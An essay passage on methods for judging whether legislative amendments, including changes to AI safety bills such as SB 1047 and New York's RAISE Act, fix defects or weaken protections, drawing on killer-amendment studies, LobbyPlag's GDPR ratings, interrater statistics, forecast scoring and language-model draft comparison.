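*"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (Wilkerson 1999) examined 76 alleged killer amendments from the two Congresses between 1993 and 1996. Wilkerson used archival sources to trace what happened to each bill and members' voting records to look for strategic votes. He could not attribute any bill's defeat to any of these amendments. If the 76 were a random sample, finding no cases would still be compatible with up to about 5% of alleged killer amendments defeating their bills.

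Some of the 76 warnings may still have been correct. If legislators recognise a killer amendment and vote it down, the bill can survive even though the warning was right. The study measures how often alleged killer amendments kill bills, not how often people misjudge them. Warnings about AI bills have the same problem. If advocates say that deleting a duty would ruin a bill and the sponsor therefore keeps the duty, nobody finds out whether they were right.

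Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, examined why a few killer amendments succeed. They added two cases from the years after the Civil War to the three that scholars had already identified. All five amendments concerned race, an issue on which members found it hard to cast strategic votes that their constituents might misunderstand.

These cases had come to light largely by accident, so Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, searched systematically. They took every recorded vote in the House of Representatives from 1953 to 2004 and narrowed the list in stages:

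1. The House defeated 134 measures on a recorded final vote.
2. In 26 of these cases, it had first adopted an amendment by a recorded vote.
3. In 20 of the 26, the pattern of votes suggested that the amendment might have brought in a second issue that split the bill's supporters.
4. Closer statistical tests left one likely killer, the Powell Amendment, and seven bills with possible ones.
5. After reading about the politics of each case, the researchers judged that five amendments appeared to be killers, four of them new to the literature.

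Even five is a cautious count of apparent cases, because the researchers usually can't observe whether the original bill had a majority. Once the House amends a bill, it normally never votes on the old text. Similarly, nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 with the audits included.

Records can sometimes show how a bill would have fared without an amendment. Scholars disputed for years whether the Powell Amendment had killed the school bill. Researchers then found the party's private count of how members expected to vote, which indicated that the unamended bill would have passed. In a case involving money for the College of William and Mary, the House voted on the original text two months after the amended version failed. For AI bills, a governor's correspondence or a sponsor's private vote count could one day show whether a concession was necessary.

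Votes alone don't show whether an amendment fixes a bill or weakens it, because either kind of change can win over the bill's opponents. For example, the New York Senate's nearly unanimous vote for the RAISE rewrite doesn't show how much protection the new text removed.

### Rating amendments in the European Parliament

Other researchers have rated amendments one by one. In 1999, the political scientists George Tsebelis and Anastassios Kalandrakis graded the European Parliament's amendments to laws on chemical pollution by significance. They classed about 15% as important or very important, and found that important amendments were about as likely to be accepted as minor ones. Amie Kreppel separated amendments that clarified a proposal from those that changed policy, and found that clarifications were more likely to succeed. Both methods distinguish between kinds of amendment, but neither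 identifies those that weakened protection without fixing a defect.

LobbyPlag came closer to answering that question. Data journalists founded the project with europe-v-facebook.org, a student group in Vienna, to track lobbying over what became the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. *Lobbying and its influence on the draft of a General Data Protection Regulation* (Schildberger, 2016) reports that members of the European Parliament submitted 3,999 amendments to the draft. LobbyPlag analysed more than 3,100 of them and rated whether each would strengthen data protection, weaken it or do neither.

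Futurezone's *Lobbyplag shows* reports that Austria's members submitted 193 amendments, of which LobbyPlag rated 100 as strengthening protection, 57 as weakening it and 36 as neutral. In March 2015, LobbyPlag rated 151 changes by national governments and found that 132 of them, or 87%, lowered protection. EUobserver reported that 40 of the 151 went below the EU's existing rules from 1995.

The results also show that nationality is a poor predictor of what politicians will do. German members of the Parliament had submitted more strengthening amendments than weakening ones, but LobbyPlag ranked the German government as the one that did most to weaken the draft.

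The Irish Times' *Is data privacy in the EU facing a red alert situation?* describes LobbyPlag's criteria for rating amendments. LobbyPlag gave a bad rating to changes that gave companies more leeway, loosened limits on collecting data, reduced companies' duties to the people whose data they held, or made it easier to send data outside the EU. It gave a good rating to changes in the opposite direction and a neutral rating to those whose effect was unclear. LobbyPlag admitted that it did little to put the changes in context.

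These rules rate whether an amendment makes a bill stronger or weaker, regardless of whether the old text had a defect. If LobbyPlag had applied them to SB 1047, it would have rated the change from "enabled" to "materially enabled" as weaker, because the new wording gives companies more leeway. Yet that amendment mainly exempted developers whose models had given an attacker only trivial help. A high share of "weaker" ratings can therefore include many legitimate fixes.

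Politicians raised this objection at the time. Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was responsible for the draft in the Parliament, complained of efforts to water down existing law. Out-Law News reported that his colleague Sarah Ludford denied trying to weaken data protection and said she wanted to ensure "rigour and clarity in the text". LobbyPlag's categories couldn't settle their dispute, because an amendment can make a duty both clearer and narrower. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, also thought that counting lobbyists' amendments was too simple and that analysts should ask what political problem lay behind them.

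LobbyPlag's raters were not neutral either, as they included Max Schrems, a well-known privacy campaigner. That does not make the ratings wrong, but someone from an advertising company might have rated the same text differently. The press accounts of the project give no figure for how often two raters agreed, so readers can't tell how much the results depended on who did the rating.

The project's findings were more reliable when it matched amendments to lobbyists' papers, because anyone can check whether two passages are the same. Even then, it could be unclear who had written an amendment. The Belgian member Louis Michel had 229 amendments in his name, 158 of which weakened the draft. EUobserver reported that he was said to be unaware of them. He blamed an assistant, who reportedly resigned. Schildberger found that many of the amendments had been copied word for word from the American Chamber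 of Commerce or the European Banking Federation.

### How to measure the error rate

A sound study of AI bills would start with every amendment to a fixed set of bills, including those nobody disputed. Suppose legislators make 200 changes and people dispute 20 of them. If people misjudge 8 of the 20 and 9 of the other 180, the error rate is 40% among the disputed changes but 8.5% overall. Since few people publish opinions on undisputed changes, the researchers would have to ask critics and advocates to judge the whole sample.

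They would also need to decide what counts as one amendment. Moving a duty from one section to another may alter ten clauses, and counting these as ten fixes would make the package look harmless. It would be better to group edits by purpose and list the concrete cases each group changes.

The researchers should next remove the proposers' names, the dates and any official explanation. Michel's amendments show how misleading a name can be. The researchers could also label the two texts A and B in random order, so that judges decide which is stricter without knowing which came later. Judges may still recognise a famous bill such as SB 1047, so the researchers could ask them to guess the proposer afterwards, then check whether their answers differ on the bills they recognised.

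To get a standard for scoring everybody else, two lawyers from opposed camps could classify each amendment independently. One might work for a technology trade group and the other for a safety organisation. They would use the bill's own list of harms as its purpose, which prevents some disputes like the one between Buterin and Mowshowitz. For each amendment, they would answer three questions:

- Was there a real defect in the old text?
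- Does the new text release conduct that could lead to one of the listed harms, or make a duty harder to enforce?
- Would a smaller edit have cured the defect?

If both lawyers call an amendment a fix, someone who publicly called it a loss was probably wrong. If the lawyers disagree, the study should report the amendment as contested and not mark anyone wrong. Contested amendments are likely to be the hardest to judge, so leaving them out makes everybody look more accurate. The study should therefore publish the share of contested amendments next to the error rate. Agreement between the lawyers is good evidence but not proof, because even two opposed lawyers can overlook the same thing.

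The researchers should report how far the lawyers' agreement exceeds chance. Suppose each lawyer calls 90 of 100 amendments fixes, and they agree on 80. That sounds impressive, but two people who handed out the same number of labels at random would agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

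Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example it is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about −0.11. If each lawyer had classed only 70 amendments as fixes, chance agreement would be 0.58, and the same 80 matching answers would give a kappa of about 0.52.

Small samples are not enough to show which side is more accurate. If critics make 6 errors in 40 judgments, their measured error rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. Even if advocates make twice as many errors, 12 in 40, the difference could be due to chance. With 60 errors in 400 judgments, the interval narrows to about 12% to 19%. The real uncertainty would be larger than these intervals, because amendments to the same bill tend to resemble each other and the same people judge many of them.

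### Scoring predictions

Classifying a text does not show what it will do in practice, so the study should also collect predictions and score them later. Each prediction needs a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it came true. For example, people could estimate the chance that at least one large developer will miss its first Illinois audit because it cannot find a qualified auditor.

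A simple way to score the answers is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a critic of audits says 80%, an advocate says 20%, and a developer does miss its audit for that reason, the critic scores 0.04 and the advocate 0.64. Over many predictions, accurate people score better than those who exaggerate their certainty for effect.

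Forecasts about a whole economy are much harder to score. Schildberger describes a US Chamber of Commerce study that forecast that the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's data protection law could reduce GDP by up to 3.9%. The EU's economy grew in 2018, when the law began to apply, and in 2019, but this does not prove the forecast wrong, because the economy might have grown faster without the law. A prediction of a particular cost to particular companies would have been easier to test.

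Comparing California, which dropped its audits, with Illinois, which kept them, will be difficult because the two laws cover most of the same developers. If an Illinois auditor makes a company improve its safety testing, Californians benefit too, and California's law may look more effective than it is. A better comparison might be between the same companies' behaviour before and after their first audits in 2028, though other laws and better models will also change that behaviour.

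### Comparing drafts with language models

Judging every amendment to dozens of bills would take lawyers a long time, so researchers will want to use AI. An ordinary comparison program can find every word an amendment adds or deletes. A language model could help with the harder work of tracing definitions and describing the cases the new text treats differently.

*VersionRAG* (2025), a study of AI systems that search documents with several versions, explains why laws are hard for these systems to search. Successive versions of an act repeat almost identical wording, so a search can easily return a passage from the wrong version. Software often comes with a list of changes, but a statute usually does not, so the system has to find each change by comparing two long texts. The study's test questions distinguish changes marked by a note in the act from changes that appear only in the wording.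 The second kind includes edits to definitions, which human readers of SB 1047 also found easy to miss.

A researcher can avoid part of this problem by giving the model both versions of a bill in full, since most AI bills are short enough, but the model still has to avoid confusing them. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests this with Chinese law, where a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes but kept much of their content. Legally trained annotators selected 100 pairs of old and new provisions that differ in substance. In one pair, the old law lets descendants inherit in place of a child who has died, while the new code extends this to the children of a dead brother or sister. The paper tests separately whether a model can identify what each version says and when each one applies.

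With the RAISE Act, a model might describe the June 2025 bill and the March 2026 text perfectly and still tell a company to follow the wrong one. In early 2026, human experts also had trouble working out which version to follow.

Claims that a bill lacks something need special care. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system for helping the public question the rules that govern AI. In this system, a model checks each claim against only the passages attached to it. The model may accept that a safeguard is missing only if those passages cover enough of the bill to establish the absence. If the only passage is a section that does not mention audits, the model should narrow the claim to that section. It can also label a claim "partially supported", which would suit a statement like Calvin's that an amendment "clarifies and narrows" liability.

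The most useful figure for judging amendments would be the share of important changes that a model misses. Researchers could measure it by planting changes in real bills, such as a deleted "not", a narrower definition or a duty that applies only to "large" developers, and counting how many the model finds. They should also include harmless edits to measure how often it raises a false alarm. SB 1047 would be a poor choice for this test because Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause verdicts are probably in models' training data, so a model could repeat them without comparing the texts. Bills introduced after a model's training ended would be a fairer test.
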